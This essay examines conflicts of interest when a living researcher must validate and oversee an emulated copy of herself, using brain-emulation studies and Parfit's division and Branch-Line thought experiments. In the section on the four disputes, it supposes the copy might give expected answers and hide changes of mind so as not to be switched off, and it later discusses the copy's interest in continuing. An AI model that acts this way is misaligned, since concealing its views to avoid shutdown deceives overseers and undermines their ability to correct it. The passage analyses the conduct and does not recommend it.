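# Conflicts of interest between an emulated researcher and its living original

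## What an emulated researcher is and what its original would be asked to do

An emulated researcher is software that reproduces a particular researcher's mind closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has made one. The idea interests some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because a good copy of a trusted scientist might do years of safety work in months. Someone would have to check the copy, and the obvious candidate is the original, the living person it came from, who knows better than anyone how that mind usually works.

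The original also has something to lose, because original and copy share a past, a field and a name, and once both are working they may want things that only one of them can have. There are no emulated researchers to study, so the evidence has to come from related cases: philosophers' thought experiments about people who divide, language models that imitate living people, and human judges with a stake in what they judge. Any conclusion about emulated researchers drawn from these cases is an inference.

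### Two routes to a copy

One way to make an emulated researcher is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way, as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute. Technicians would fix the brain chemically, cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each, swell every block in a gel until ordinary microscopes can pick out the synapses (the junctions between neurons), then stain and photograph it. Software would trace the wiring from the pictures. To run the model, researchers would also need to know how neurons respond to their inputs and how connections change with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that works through the costs, treats the rules for change over hours and days as the critical unknown.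 Without them, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn.

In the other route, engineers work from a person's writings, messages or interviews instead of the brain, using them to train or prompt a language model until it answers as the person would. Digital duplicates of this kind already exist. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, lets a duplicate of himself talk to the company's more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

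These routes aim at different kinds of likeness, which Sandberg and Bostrom define formally. Suppose a brain's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is outside input, and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the internal process is the same. A language model that has learned somebody's emails is at best a simulation. Someone who only reads the answers cannot easily tell a simulation from an emulation until a situation comes up that the training data did not cover.

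Training a model on brain activity instead of text falls between the two. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about the researcher davidad's plan to upload human minds before 2040, Lisa Thiergart worried that such a model might match a brain's inputs and outputs but work differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Stanford has since started a project along these lines. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, over five years.

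Scanning has so far reached the worm and the fly. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, researchers have basic models covering nearly all the neurons of each, and a human emulation is probably a few decades off. The worm's wiring diagram is complete, but the MIT doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that nobody has managed to use it to emulate the worm's brain activity.

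Imitation is further along, at least on the surface. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had 20 friends and colleagues of one author chat with both the author and a model that drew on ten years of the author's messages. They picked out the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which with so few rounds is indistinguishable from guessing. Predicting someone's opinions on unfamiliar questions is harder. In a test of 54 people that the Chinese site Huxiu covered in *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted people's answers to new situations 68.6% of the time, while the people themselves gave the same answers two weeks later 85.7% of the time. The model is now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

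Every known scanning method that can resolve synapses destroys the brain, which would leave no living original to supervise the copy. The best methods for living tissue are far too coarse, and the 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a superintelligent AI would find a way round the physical limits. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) mentions replacing the parts of a brain gradually, but that would leave no second person to do the supervising. The plan therefore has to assume either that someone invents a harmless scan or that the copy comes from the imitation route, which gives it a weaker claim to be a copy at all.

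### Why copy a safety researcher

The host of the 2023 dialogue said that making AI go well seems to require either slowing AI down or speeding up alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The host saw uploading researchers as another option, in which they would work just as they do now, only faster. The host also thought that an upload of human origin might plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model does.

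Salamon had made much of this case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human thinking. Salamon argues that emulations are "a relatively known quantity" compared with AGI because they begin with human values. (Some people go further and expect a copy to care about its original.) Emulations could also work quickly. If the leading developer is four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, that lead gives them four thousand years of research time. The developer could make many of them, because software can be copied as fast as hardware allows, and copies of one person should find it easier to coordinate than strangers do. The people in charge could also test a copy, restart it from the same saved state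 and test it again, which nobody can do with a human employee.

Salamon noted that whoever holds a copy's saved state could also keep restarting the copy to keep its goals from changing, though moral objections might rule this out. In Salamon's account, emulation is a temporary stage, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than living ones.

The 2026 memo projects far fewer and much slower emulations. One emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, at a cost of about $40,000 an hour, and would run at one to five times human speed. An hour of its thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time. One per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would run about twenty emulations. The memo also predicts that AGI will arrive first, which would remove much of the reason to emulate researchers.

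An emulation may also not be a "known quantity". Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences all change how people feel, learn or remember, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be recognisably similar to the original but have an altered personality. The memo suggests it might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would be living a life no human has lived. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned "in a sense", but lists its great power and isolation from humanity among the dangers.

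The cost figures apply to detailed brain emulation. An imitation built on a language model would be cheap, fast and easy to run in thousands of copies. But nobody could assume that it had the original's known character, so somebody would have to vouch for it.

### Ruth Tamm and her copy

Suppose a fictional researcher, Ruth Tamm, works on detecting deception in AI systems. She made her name with a paper in 2019, and she has spent six years trying to prove that a certain kind of test cannot be fooled. Half of the proof is in a notebook. A laboratory then copies her without harming her. The copy remembers the paper, the six years of work and the notebook, and both it and Tamm intend to finish the proof.

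Philosophers call this sort of event fission, in which one person divides into two who are each psychologically continuous with the earlier person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. Ruth in June is continuous in this way with Ruth in March, and so is the copy if the copying worked. After March, Ruth and the copy have different experiences, and their psychologies begin to diverge.

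The laboratory asks Ruth to do two jobs, validation and oversight. In validation, she checks whether the copy thinks and answers as she would. For example, she and the copy might each assess the same twenty unpublished grant proposals. She would then read its verdicts and reasons and report whether they could have been hers. In oversight, she decides which of the copy's results to accept and what it may do. When the copy proposes a new way of training the laboratory's models and asks for access to the training machines, Ruth approves or refuses the request.

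Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the other. A faithful copy can still be wrong, because Ruth is sometimes wrong, and a copy that has drifted far from her can still produce a correct proof.

Validation also cannot require an emulation to match its original exactly, only to stay within the range of what the original might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom expected even a good emulation to diverge from its original, since brains are noisy and probably chaotic. The people in the HugAgent test failed to match their own answers about one time in seven. So Ruth cannot simply count mismatches. She has to decide whether she could have given an answer that she did not give, and what she would like to be true can influence that decision. In the personalised Turing test in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, outsiders who know the person judge instead, by trying to tell the emulation's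 responses from the original's.

Ruth and the copy could fall out over at least four things.

In June the copy finishes the proof, which raises the question of who gets credit. Ruth and the copy both wanted the proof to exist, but Ruth also wanted to be the one who proved it. That is an indexical preference, a preference about "me", and the copy inherited it, so the copy wanted to be the one who proved it too. Making the copy more faithful would not help, because it has this wish as a result of being copied faithfully.

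A month later the copy reports a flaw in the 2019 paper. Ruth, as overseer, must decide whether the finding stands, and her reputation depends on that paper. The copy remembers writing it too, though it is less clear that anyone would blame the copy. If the copy publishes something foolish as "Tamm", readers will also hold that against Ruth.

The laboratory will pay to keep the copy running after December only if Ruth reports that it is still a good likeness. If the copy wants to go on existing, as Ruth presumably would in its place, it has a reason to give the answers she expects and to keep quiet about where it has changed its mind. Ruth could have a reason to report against the copy, if it is making her redundant, or in its favor, if her job depends on overseeing it.

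Then in November a parliamentary committee asks for Dr Tamm's opinion on the release of a new AI model. Ruth would release it, but the copy would not. If the copy has run at five times human speed since the split in March, it has had more than three years to think, while she has had eight months. Both can sincerely claim to speak for the woman who walked into the laboratory in March, but the committee wants one opinion.

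### Conflict of interest, error and shared blind spots

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest* (National Academies, 2009) defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A medical researcher's primary interest might be the integrity of the research or the welfare of patients, while Ruth's is a correct verdict on the copy and its work. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* page, quoting the same report, lists money, professional advancement and recognition for personal achievement among the secondary interests. The last two cover credit and reputation well enough. The list doesn't include an interest in whether a copy keeps running or in who counts as speaking for a person, but both fit the general definition.

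The definition depends on a person's circumstances, so someone can have a conflict of interest without behaving badly. Ruth may be right to reject the copy's objection to her 2019 paper, but she still has a conflict of interest, and the laboratory has less reason to rely on her ruling than on a disinterested colleague's.

If Ruth misreads a line of the proof when she is tired, the mistake is as likely to favour the copy as to count against it, and a second reading will probably catch it. But a stake in the outcome tends to bias her rulings in the same direction each time, so asking her to rule on more cases, or to take longer over them, may not correct the bias.

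Some mistakes don't come from a conflict of interest and still survive any number of readings. Suppose Ruth learned a lemma in a slightly wrong form as a student. Her copy remembers the same wrong form and uses it in the proof, and Ruth checks the proof and finds nothing wrong, even though both are honest and careful. A more accurate copy makes this worse because it shares more of her blind spots, and removing Ruth's stake in the result would not help. To catch such mistakes, the laboratory needs a mathematician who learned the subject somewhere else.

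A single bad ruling may look the same from outside whichever of these caused it, and Ruth herself may not know the cause. The laboratory could get some evidence by giving the disputed finding to a colleague who has similar training to Ruth's but no stake in the 2019 paper. If the colleague accepts what Ruth rejected, her stake becomes a more likely explanation and a blind spot from their training a less likely one. A second copy of Ruth would be a poor choice for this check because it would remember writing the paper.

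## Parfit's divided author: two people who want to write the same book

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined people much like Ruth Tamm and her copy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described an operation that turns one person into two, and argued that anyone facing it should regard it as about as good as going on living. He conceded that the two people might get in each other's way, but he treated this as a small qualification, and his examples take up less than two pages. A laboratory that wants one of the two to supervise the other has more reason to worry about these conflicts than he did.

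### My Division

Parfit builds up to the operation in steps. Suppose surgeons move his whole brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain has failed. The person who wakes up has Parfit's memories, character and plans, and Parfit takes this person to be himself in a new body. People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled half of the brain, so he would also survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other.

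Parfit imagines a case he calls My Division, an idea he credits to David Wiggins. In it, he is one of three identical triplets. His body is dying, his brothers' brains are dying, and each brother's body receives half of Parfit's brain. Two people wake up, and each believes that he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has Parfit's character.

No surgeon could divide a person this way, because each half of the brain would need the full range of abilities, and the lower brain probably cannot be split without damage. Parfit regarded these obstacles as merely technical, because he thought the strangest part, the division of consciousness, had already happened. Some patients with severe epilepsy seemed to have two separate streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the fibres between their hemispheres to treat it.

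Parfit considers four answers to the question of what happens to him in the operation. The first is that he does not survive, but he would have survived if just one transplant had worked, and it would be odd if a second success killed him. The second and third are that he survives as the person with the left half of his brain, or as the person with the right half. But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one of these people rather than the other.

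The remaining answer is that he survives as both. If this means there is now one person with two bodies and a divided mind, then the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and meet years later without recognising each other. If they played tennis, we would have to say that one man was playing against himself. If it means instead that the two together make up a third person, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown, it would be hard to say how many people were fighting in a duel between them.

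Parfit concludes that the question is empty. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, anyone who knew which members had joined which new party would have known what happened, even without deciding whether the old party still existed. If we insist on an answer for My Division, he thinks the best one is that neither resulting person is him. *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (Parfit, 1993) explains that he meant only that this description is the simplest and least arbitrary. He did not think it was true, because our concept of a person does not settle the matter.

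### Why division is about as good as survival

Parfit denies that division is anything like as bad as death, even if neither of the resulting people is him. His relation to each of them is the same as it would have been to a sole survivor, who would have been him, so nothing is missing from it. Dreading division as death would be like hearing of a drug that doubles a person's remaining years and thinking that taking it was death. Division also adds years of life, though they run side by side.

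Parfit puts the argument as a formula, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity, and R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person. Most people are sure that PI has value. Parfit argues that R must keep most of its value without U, because whether U holds depends on whether somebody else exists, perhaps in the next hospital ward, and that person's existence changes nothing in the relation between Parfit and the patient in this one. U might still add something to R's value, make no difference to it, or even take a little away.

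Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters, but argues that continuing as a single person does, and cites other philosophers in support. Raymond Martin thinks it is almost impossible to imagine oneself in a future that contains two candidates for being oneself. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that rational planning needs one future self who will carry out the plans. Susan Wolf asks how several successors would divide one person's property and obligations.

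In a note to an earlier essay, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit conceded that multiplication might bring "too much" and threaten his integrity, which would make it not quite as good as ordinary survival. He compared it to marriage, saying that being married twice perhaps cannot be quite as good as being married once, but that it would be absurd to equate it with staying single.

Ruth's case also differs from Parfit's My Division, in which each resulting person has half of the original brain. Ruth keeps her whole brain, and the copy has none of it. (Parfit's Branch-Line Case, in which a replica appears while the original is still alive, is closer.) Parfit believed that R could have any cause, so a copy made from a scan would be enough. But as he acknowledged in 1993, My Division neither requires nor supports that belief. Someone could accept the whole argument and still hold that only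 the survival of her brain gives Ruth what matters. Suikkanen notes in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that Parfit briefly adopted animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal, in the 1990s before returning to a more sophisticated version of his earlier position.

Ruth and the copy are rivals because they want the same thing, whatever caused the desire and whichever of them counts as the survivor.

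### The book, the two careers and the elopement

Parfit's argument is meant to reassure the person who is about to divide. In March, Ruth can look forward to two lives, each connected to hers in the way that matters. But the two later people are not connected to each other in that way because, as Parfit points out, psychological continuity carries over from link to link only in one direction in time. So even if Ruth accepted every step of the argument in March, it gives her no reason in June to count the copy's success as her own.

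When Parfit lists the drawbacks of division, he supposes that he most wants to write a certain book. Each of the two resulting people would also most want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. He adds that the woman he loves would love them both, but could not give both her undivided attention.

Parfit does not say how the two would settle who writes the book, and how hard that is depends a lot on what they want. Suppose each values the book's existence at w and being its author at c. If one of them writes it, the writer gets w + c and the other gets w. If c is zero, they only have to decide who does the work, and the other is free to do something else. If c is large, they are rivals, however much they both care about the book. Agreeing about everything doesn't help, because two people with the same tastes prefer the same job, and at first neither can honestly claim to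 want it more. Colleagues with different tastes can often each take the job they prefer.

Parfit's more cheerful example is a man who strongly wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher. If he divides, each successor can pursue one career, and Parfit expects each to take pride and joy in the other's achievements, as parents do in their children's. This could make division better than ordinary survival. Like the two authors, the successors have the same aims, but they have two careers to divide between them instead of one book.

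This probably works only if he wants the two careers about equally. If he clearly preferred writing novels, both successors would too, and one of them would spend his life on his second choice. He might still be glad about the other's novels, but that would be harder.

In his last example, Parfit is torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire, and he considers leaving one to each successor. But the successor who gets the duty is as torn as Parfit was, and can reasonably ask why he should be the one to do it. If both successors can satisfy the desire, probably both will, and nobody will do the duty. Parfit sees a way out if only one can satisfy the desire, for example if it is to elope with someone who wants only one companion. The two then compete, and the loser may "grudgingly" do the duty.

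Parfit anticipates the objection that if the man's ambition is that he himself be a successful novelist, and he will be neither of the resulting people, then somebody else's novels do not fulfil it. He replies that there is no further fact about whether the novelist is him, and that it would be a mistake to let the ambition's fulfilment depend on which description we choose. This is a fairly persuasive answer to the man before the operation, but it does little for the two men afterwards, because each now says "I" about a different person. The philosopher can't become the author of the novels by choosing another description of the operation. The same problem applies to Ruth's wish to be the one who proves the theorem, once she and the copy have separated.

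### The theorem and the transcripts

Once Ruth's proof exists, anyone can use it. She and her copy can both build their next tests on it, and a laboratory that cares only about safety has no reason to mind which of them found it. But only one of them can be the first to prove the theorem alone. They could share the credit by signing the paper together, but each remembers wanting to prove it herself.

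If they race, the laboratory also loses some of what it hoped to gain by copying her. Ruth and the copy start from the same half-finished proof with the same habits of thought, so they are likely to try the same steps early on and repeat much of each other's work. If the copy runs several times faster than she does, it will probably win, and she will then have to decide whether its proof is acceptable.

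The example of the two careers suggests choosing someone to emulate who has more good ideas than time to pursue them. If Ruth also had a plan for a new kind of test, and cared about it as much as about the proof, she and the copy could take one project each. A researcher whose whole career depends on one theorem would be a worse choice, even if she were the better mathematician.

Ruth and her copy both hate dull work. Suppose somebody has to read ten thousand transcripts of a model's answers to check whether one of Ruth's tests mislabelled any of them. If the laboratory has interesting research for both, they will both want to do that instead, and the transcripts will go unread. If only one is allowed to work on the proof, the other might reluctantly read the transcripts.

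Supervising the copy could easily become a duty of this kind. Ruth would rather prove theorems than check them. If the copy gets the research, she will be checking work she wanted to do herself and lost. She may skim it out of boredom, or judge it more harshly than anyone else's out of resentment. Parfit does not consider how well the loser does the duty, so this goes beyond his example. But when two people have the same ambitions and one gets the work while the other has to check it, the checker seems likely to do so grudgingly.

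The laboratory could try to prevent disputes with a rule about who keeps what. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who already exists as software and is deciding whether to allow a copy. For simplicity, Hanson assumes that the original keeps everything exclusive, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy starts from scratch. This rule would settle who has Ruth's office and salary, but not who has the half-finished proof, because the copy remembers what is in the notebook even if it isn't allowed to see it again. The rule also doesn't end the competition in Hanson's example, where the lawyer still has to weigh the pleasure of more company against the effect of another lawyer on wages. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

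A rule could also determine which of them counts as "Ruth Tamm" in contracts and journals. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit accepts that the law might need answers to questions about identity in strange cases, but he regards these answers as "mere decisions". The journal would then know whose name to print, but the one who lost the name would still want it.

### Assigning the roles before the copying

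Perhaps Ruth could settle these matters in March, while there is only one of her. Parfit describes how she might begin. A person can ordinarily intend only her own actions. Ruth cannot, for example, make a colleague go to Venice just by intending it. Someone about to divide can also intend what her successors will do, because both will wake up with her plans. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, called such plans q-intentions, and in the later book he called them quasi-intentions. If he were about to divide, he could quasi-intend that one successor roam the world and the other stay at home, and they would do so unless they changed their minds.

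Parfit says that his two successors might change their minds, but he does not find this especially troubling, since he might also change his mind in an ordinary life. He thinks a firm intention formed before the operation would guide both successors as reliably as it would guide him if he never had the operation.

This seems right about each successor separately, but it is too optimistic about a plan that needs both of them. If each has a 90 per cent chance of sticking to the plan, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is only 81 per cent. Their decisions may well not be independent, and the temptation to defect is also uneven. If Ruth's plan gives one of them the proof and the other the transcripts, the one with the proof has little reason to reconsider, while the other is reminded daily of a reason to do so.

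In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Parfit sets two conditions for giving successors different tasks. The person must be able to tell the successors apart in advance, such as by calling them "the left-hander" and "the right-hander". To be confident in the plan, the person must also have reason to believe that neither successor will change their mind about the intention they inherit. He concludes that the method cannot solve a conflict between duty and desire, because the successor assigned the duty would face the same dilemma. So quasi-intentions are most dependable in cases like the two careers, where there was little to disagree about, and least dependable for work that nobody wants.

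Ruth easily meets the condition that the successors can be told apart, since one will have her body and the other will be software. But this also makes it easier for her to be unfair. In My Division the two patients are alike, and Parfit has no reason to favour either. If Ruth expects to wake up in her own body, she may keep the proof for the original and leave the transcripts to the copy. The copy will then remember making this plan and expecting to benefit from it. The laboratory could draw lots for the proof after the copying, so that in March Ruth would have to choose terms she could accept in either position. It could not draw lots for oversight, because its plan relies on the original doing that.

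An agreement also takes two people, and in March there is only one. Ruth is making something closer to a resolution, and people can usually abandon their own resolutions without wronging anyone. She could give it more force by promising the laboratory, which will still be there afterwards and can hold both Ruth and the copy to it. The copy might object that it never promised anything and only remembers somebody else promising. Parfit's view gives this excuse little support, because the copy has the memory, the reasons and the resolution, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether we call it the same person. Someone who thinks that identity does matter could take the excuse more seriously.

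Even a sincere promise may not last. Parfit thought that the direct connections between a person and their successor weaken over time, as memories fade and new ambitions replace old ones. For a copy that runs several times faster than Ruth, this would happen sooner by the calendar, so an arrangement that suits her for a year might suit the copy for only a few months. The copy may also change its mind for a good reason that the laboratory would want to know about, such as finding a better test that makes the transcripts irrelevant.

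A workable agreement would probably require little self-denial from either of them. Ruth could agree in March that she and the copy will publish the proof jointly if either finishes it, take turns at the dull work, and review their roles every few months of the copy's own time. She cannot know then that the copy will find a flaw in her 2019 paper, but she can agree that neither of them will rule on any challenge to work they both remember doing. The laboratory could enforce that clause itself by sending the challenge to somebody else.

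## Parfit's Branch-Line case: when only one of the two will go on living

An agreement to share credit and take turns at dull work can last only if Ruth and the copy are both there to keep it. In another thought experiment, Parfit's Branch-Line case, the original will soon die and the copy will live on. With an emulated researcher, the copy would more likely be the one to die, because it is software that a laboratory can switch off.

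### The scanner that leaves the traveller behind

Parfit's narrator travels to Mars by Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact Replica from new matter. He has made the trip many times, but one day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the New Scanner records people without destroying them, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. A man in a white coat then tells him that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he should expect it to fail within a few days.

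The Replica, who is healthy, tries to console the narrator. He loves the narrator's wife, and the two of them will care for the children. He will finish the narrator's book, since he has the drafts and all the narrator's intentions for it. The narrator recently tried to comfort a dying friend in the same way, and now finds out how little it helps. "All these facts console me a little," he admits, but he will still lose consciousness forever.

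Parfit thinks the narrator should be much more consoled than this. He argues that what matters is the psychological link he calls Relation R, and the Replica has that link to the man who pressed the button this morning. The Replica lacks only the few hours the man on Earth has lived since then, and Parfit uses two analogies to argue that such a small gap cannot matter much.

Parfit had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour and then erased his memory of the second half-hour. If he solved a practical problem in that half-hour, he had to write himself a letter about it, as if to another person, and he once found such a letter under his razor. Hardly anyone would regard falling asleep after such a half-hour as dying. The pill case has no second person, so Parfit adds an imaginary exam in which he divides his mind for ten minutes. Each stream of thought is unaware of the other's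 thoughts, and one hand has to pass a letter to the other hand.

Parfit concedes that his view is especially hard to believe in this case. Before pressing the button, he can look forward to forty years on Mars. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward again along the Replica's life. He expects anyone to find this difficult, so he doesn't count the difficulty as an objection.

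In *A Response*, a reply to the philosopher Grant Gillett, Parfit also states the claim in reverse, saying that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. He separates two kinds of concern about the future. Derivative concern comes from wanting other things, such as finishing a book or protecting one's children, and the Replica's promises relieve most of it. Direct concern is the dread of pain and death, which such promises cannot remove. Parfit says that convincing himself of his view again "for a while stuns" this dread, but that it returns when he forgets the arguments.

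### Whether the dying man has lost anything

Parfit's story ends just as the two men begin to talk. Read (2015) argues in *The Tale Parfit Tells* that this is too early, because the conversation would show that they are already different people. The man on Earth has to come to terms with his own death, and the man on Mars with somebody else's. Read also finds the distance between the planets "excessively convenient", since it keeps the two from competing.

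Read therefore turns to *The Prestige*, Christopher Nolan's film of a novel by Christopher Priest, in which both men are in the same room. A magician called Angier acquires a machine that leaves him where he is and creates a second Angier some distance away. The first time it works, the man in the machine grabs a pistol and shoots the new arrival, who has just begun to protest. On later nights, the man in the machine falls through a trapdoor and drowns, while the other takes the applause. Read concludes that both are equally real and that neither may dispose of the other.

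Parfit could accept most of this. He says that the Replica is another person, who feels nothing when the narrator pinches himself. He denies only that this matters as much as people suppose. Read expects him to answer that the film merely restates the intuitions his argument was meant to overcome, and then asks why those intuitions are so hard to shift. Parfit agreed in a letter to Read in 2012 that they are "very hard to give up". He explains this by saying that people believe their survival is a deep further fact, beyond the physical and psychological connections. This describes the intuition but doesn't really explain why it is so hard to give up.

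The murders are weaker evidence than Read suggests, because Angier is obsessed with beating a rival, and a man facing a pistol would be terrified on any theory of identity. But Read also points out that one Angier happens to be standing nearer the gun. The one who shoots has no better claim to live than the one he kills. An original who can switch off a copy is in a similar position, whereas nobody in Parfit's story chooses who dies.

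Peter Unger's *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value* (1990) argues that Parfit and others "vastly" underrated physical continuity of the body, and especially of the brain. It defends an account of identity that is concerned with the mind but physically based. As Parfit reports the view, what matters is that enough of a person's brain goes on existing to support minimal psychological functioning. The man on Earth is about to lose that much of his brain, and on this view it doesn't help him that somebody on Mars has a brain just like his.

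Parfit compares attachment to a particular brain with the wish to keep one's original wedding ring instead of an identical new one. He thinks it reasonable to care about this a little, but irrational to care a great deal. He also imagines artificial eyes that give a blind person the same visual experiences as natural ones, and argues that this would be just as good as seeing, even if we refused to call it that. In both comparisons, he treats the brain as a means of having a certain mental life, as an eye is a means of having visual experiences. Someone who agrees with Unger would deny that the brain is only a means.

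Unger also claims that a case in which the original person does not strictly survive is never as good as one in which he does. *Points of Concern* (Beck 2000) describes a counterexample from Raymond Martin. Surgeons divide the brain of John, a healthy twenty-year-old, and put each half into a body just like his. One of the two people lives normally. The other lies unconscious without ageing, while a radio link keeps his half of the brain up to date. When the first dies thirty years later, the second wakes with all the first man's memories and a young body. Strictly speaking, neither is John, yet John could reasonably prefer this to an ordinary life.

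Beck adds that Unger's claim would not defeat Parfit even if it were true, because Parfit's argument about division needs only the conclusion that identity is not all that matters. This seems right, but it offers little consolation to the man on Earth, who could agree that identity isn't everything and still think he was losing a great deal. To console him, Parfit needs the stronger claim that the man is losing almost nothing.

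Unger also worries, as Parfit mentions in a note, that division brings a "loss of focus". He presumably means that a life has one centre, and that a duplicate takes something from that life merely by being a second centre. Two of the views that Savage collects are similar. Marya Schechtman thinks of a person's life as a story, which needs a single protagonist, and Mark Johnston argues that someone who divided could not identify with any one later person as especially important.

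If that is right, Ruth Tamm loses something when the copy starts work, even if it never competes with her for anything, because she is no longer the only one people can ask for her opinion. She would get some of this back if the copy stopped, which gives her a reason to want it gone that is unrelated to money or credit. The copy could have the same reason to want her gone.

### Switching off the copy

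Suppose the laboratory plans to switch off the copy in November, after running it at five times human speed since March. Somebody tells the copy not to worry, because Ruth, its original, will live on.

Parfit's argument works in this direction too. The copy is related to Ruth much as the man on Earth is related to his Replica, since each pair shares everything up to the split and nothing after it. To take comfort, the copy would have to direct its concern back to March and then forward through Ruth's life. *Fission, sameness, and survival*, a paper on the Branch-Line case, argues that, on Parfit's own definitions, Relation R holds across the two branches as well as along them. The copy could then regard Ruth as its survivor without first looking back to March. But the paper presents this result as a fault in Parfit's argument, and Parfit tried to exclude it by tracing continuity in only one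 direction in time.

The copy can take no such comfort from Unger's view, because it never ran on Ruth's brain. The view implies that the copy was never Ruth, but the copy may still be somebody, so it doesn't follow that switching it off kills nobody. Neither philosopher's argument about survival settles whether an emulation would be conscious. If it would not be, switching it off could not be bad for it, though the laboratory might still lose valuable work.

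If the copy is conscious and Parfit is right, the consolation weakens the longer the two have been apart. After an hour at human speed, the comparison with the sleeping pill is quite good, because the copy would lose only an hour of memories and could leave Ruth a letter about anything useful. But the time apart has to be measured in the copy's own time. In one hour on the laboratory's clock, a copy running at five times human speed lives through most of a working day, and one running at the thousandfold speed that Salamon imagined lives through about six weeks.

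After a month at five times human speed, the copy has lived five months of its own, and a letter could pass on only part of that. The letter could give Ruth a finished proof, but probably not the feel for the subject that the copy gained while working on it. The copy may also want things that Ruth does not. Parfit's narrator can trust the Replica to finish the book because the Replica wants to finish it. If the copy has spent two months building a case against Ruth's 2019 paper, it cannot expect her to continue that work. So the consolation is weakest when the two disagree, which is also when Ruth is most likely to want the copy switched off.

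Even Parfit would offer much less comfort after several years. If the Replica had lived separately for forty years, he says, the dying man's prospect would be better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". An overlap of ten minutes would hardly matter. He doesn't say when between the two the answer changes, and his view doesn't require such a point, since psychological connections weaken by degrees. A copy running at five times human speed would live forty years in eight calendar years, and one running at a thousand times human speed would do so in about two weeks.

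Other people would also have lost someone. Parfit quotes Bernard Williams on a woman, Mary Smith, whom a machine has copied many times. As their experiences differ, the copies become "increasingly individual personalities", and a man might love one of them even though she is a Mary Smith. Similarly, colleagues who had worked with Ruth's copy for years might not regard Ruth as a replacement.

Ruth could test the consolation by imagining the equivalent for herself. By November the copy has lived about three years and four months since the split. Suppose a treatment would save Ruth's life by erasing her last three years and four months and give her eight months of different memories instead. She would probably take it if the alternative was death, but she would not call it harmless.

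Even a copy that had been running for ten minutes, and had no fear of death, could have another complaint, that switching it off would be a waste. Parfit claims that dying with a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival, which is one life, but he does not claim that one life is as good as two. By his comparison with the life-doubling drug, switching off the copy takes away the extra years.

The laboratory could avoid some of the loss by saving the copy's state before stopping it. A copy that someone later restarts has lost calendar time but none of its memories, rather like Martin's sleeper before he wakes. Saving the state is much better for the copy than erasure if somebody restarts it, but makes little difference otherwise.

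### An argument that suits the survivor

In Parfit's story, the Replica tells the dying man not to be concerned, though the Replica will get the man's wife, his book and forty more years of life. This is a slight reason to distrust the reassurance, but the Replica didn't damage the man's heart and cannot mend it. Ruth would have a more serious conflict of interest if she consoled the copy and also decided whether to switch it off. Switching it off would remove the main advocate of the objection to her 2019 paper and make her the only Ruth Tamm again.

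People can sincerely find such an argument more convincing when it suits them. In *A Response*, Parfit continues the story with the Replica, now called Backup, on trial for a crime that the original committed. The judge holds that the psychological connections between the two are enough to make Backup guilty. Backup protests that these connections are irrelevant because he did not exist when the crime took place. Parfit uses the trial to ask whether anyone can deserve punishment if identity is not a further fact. But Backup had earlier relied on the same connections to tell the original not to worry, and he stops believing that they matter when he could lose his freedom because of them.

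Ruth could be inconsistent in the same way. If the copy asks for a share of her notebook or salary, she may say it is a separate person with no claim to them. If it asks to keep running, she may say it is so nearly her that nothing will be lost by shutting it down. She could perhaps defend both answers, since property and survival are different matters, but it would be reasonable to ask her to.

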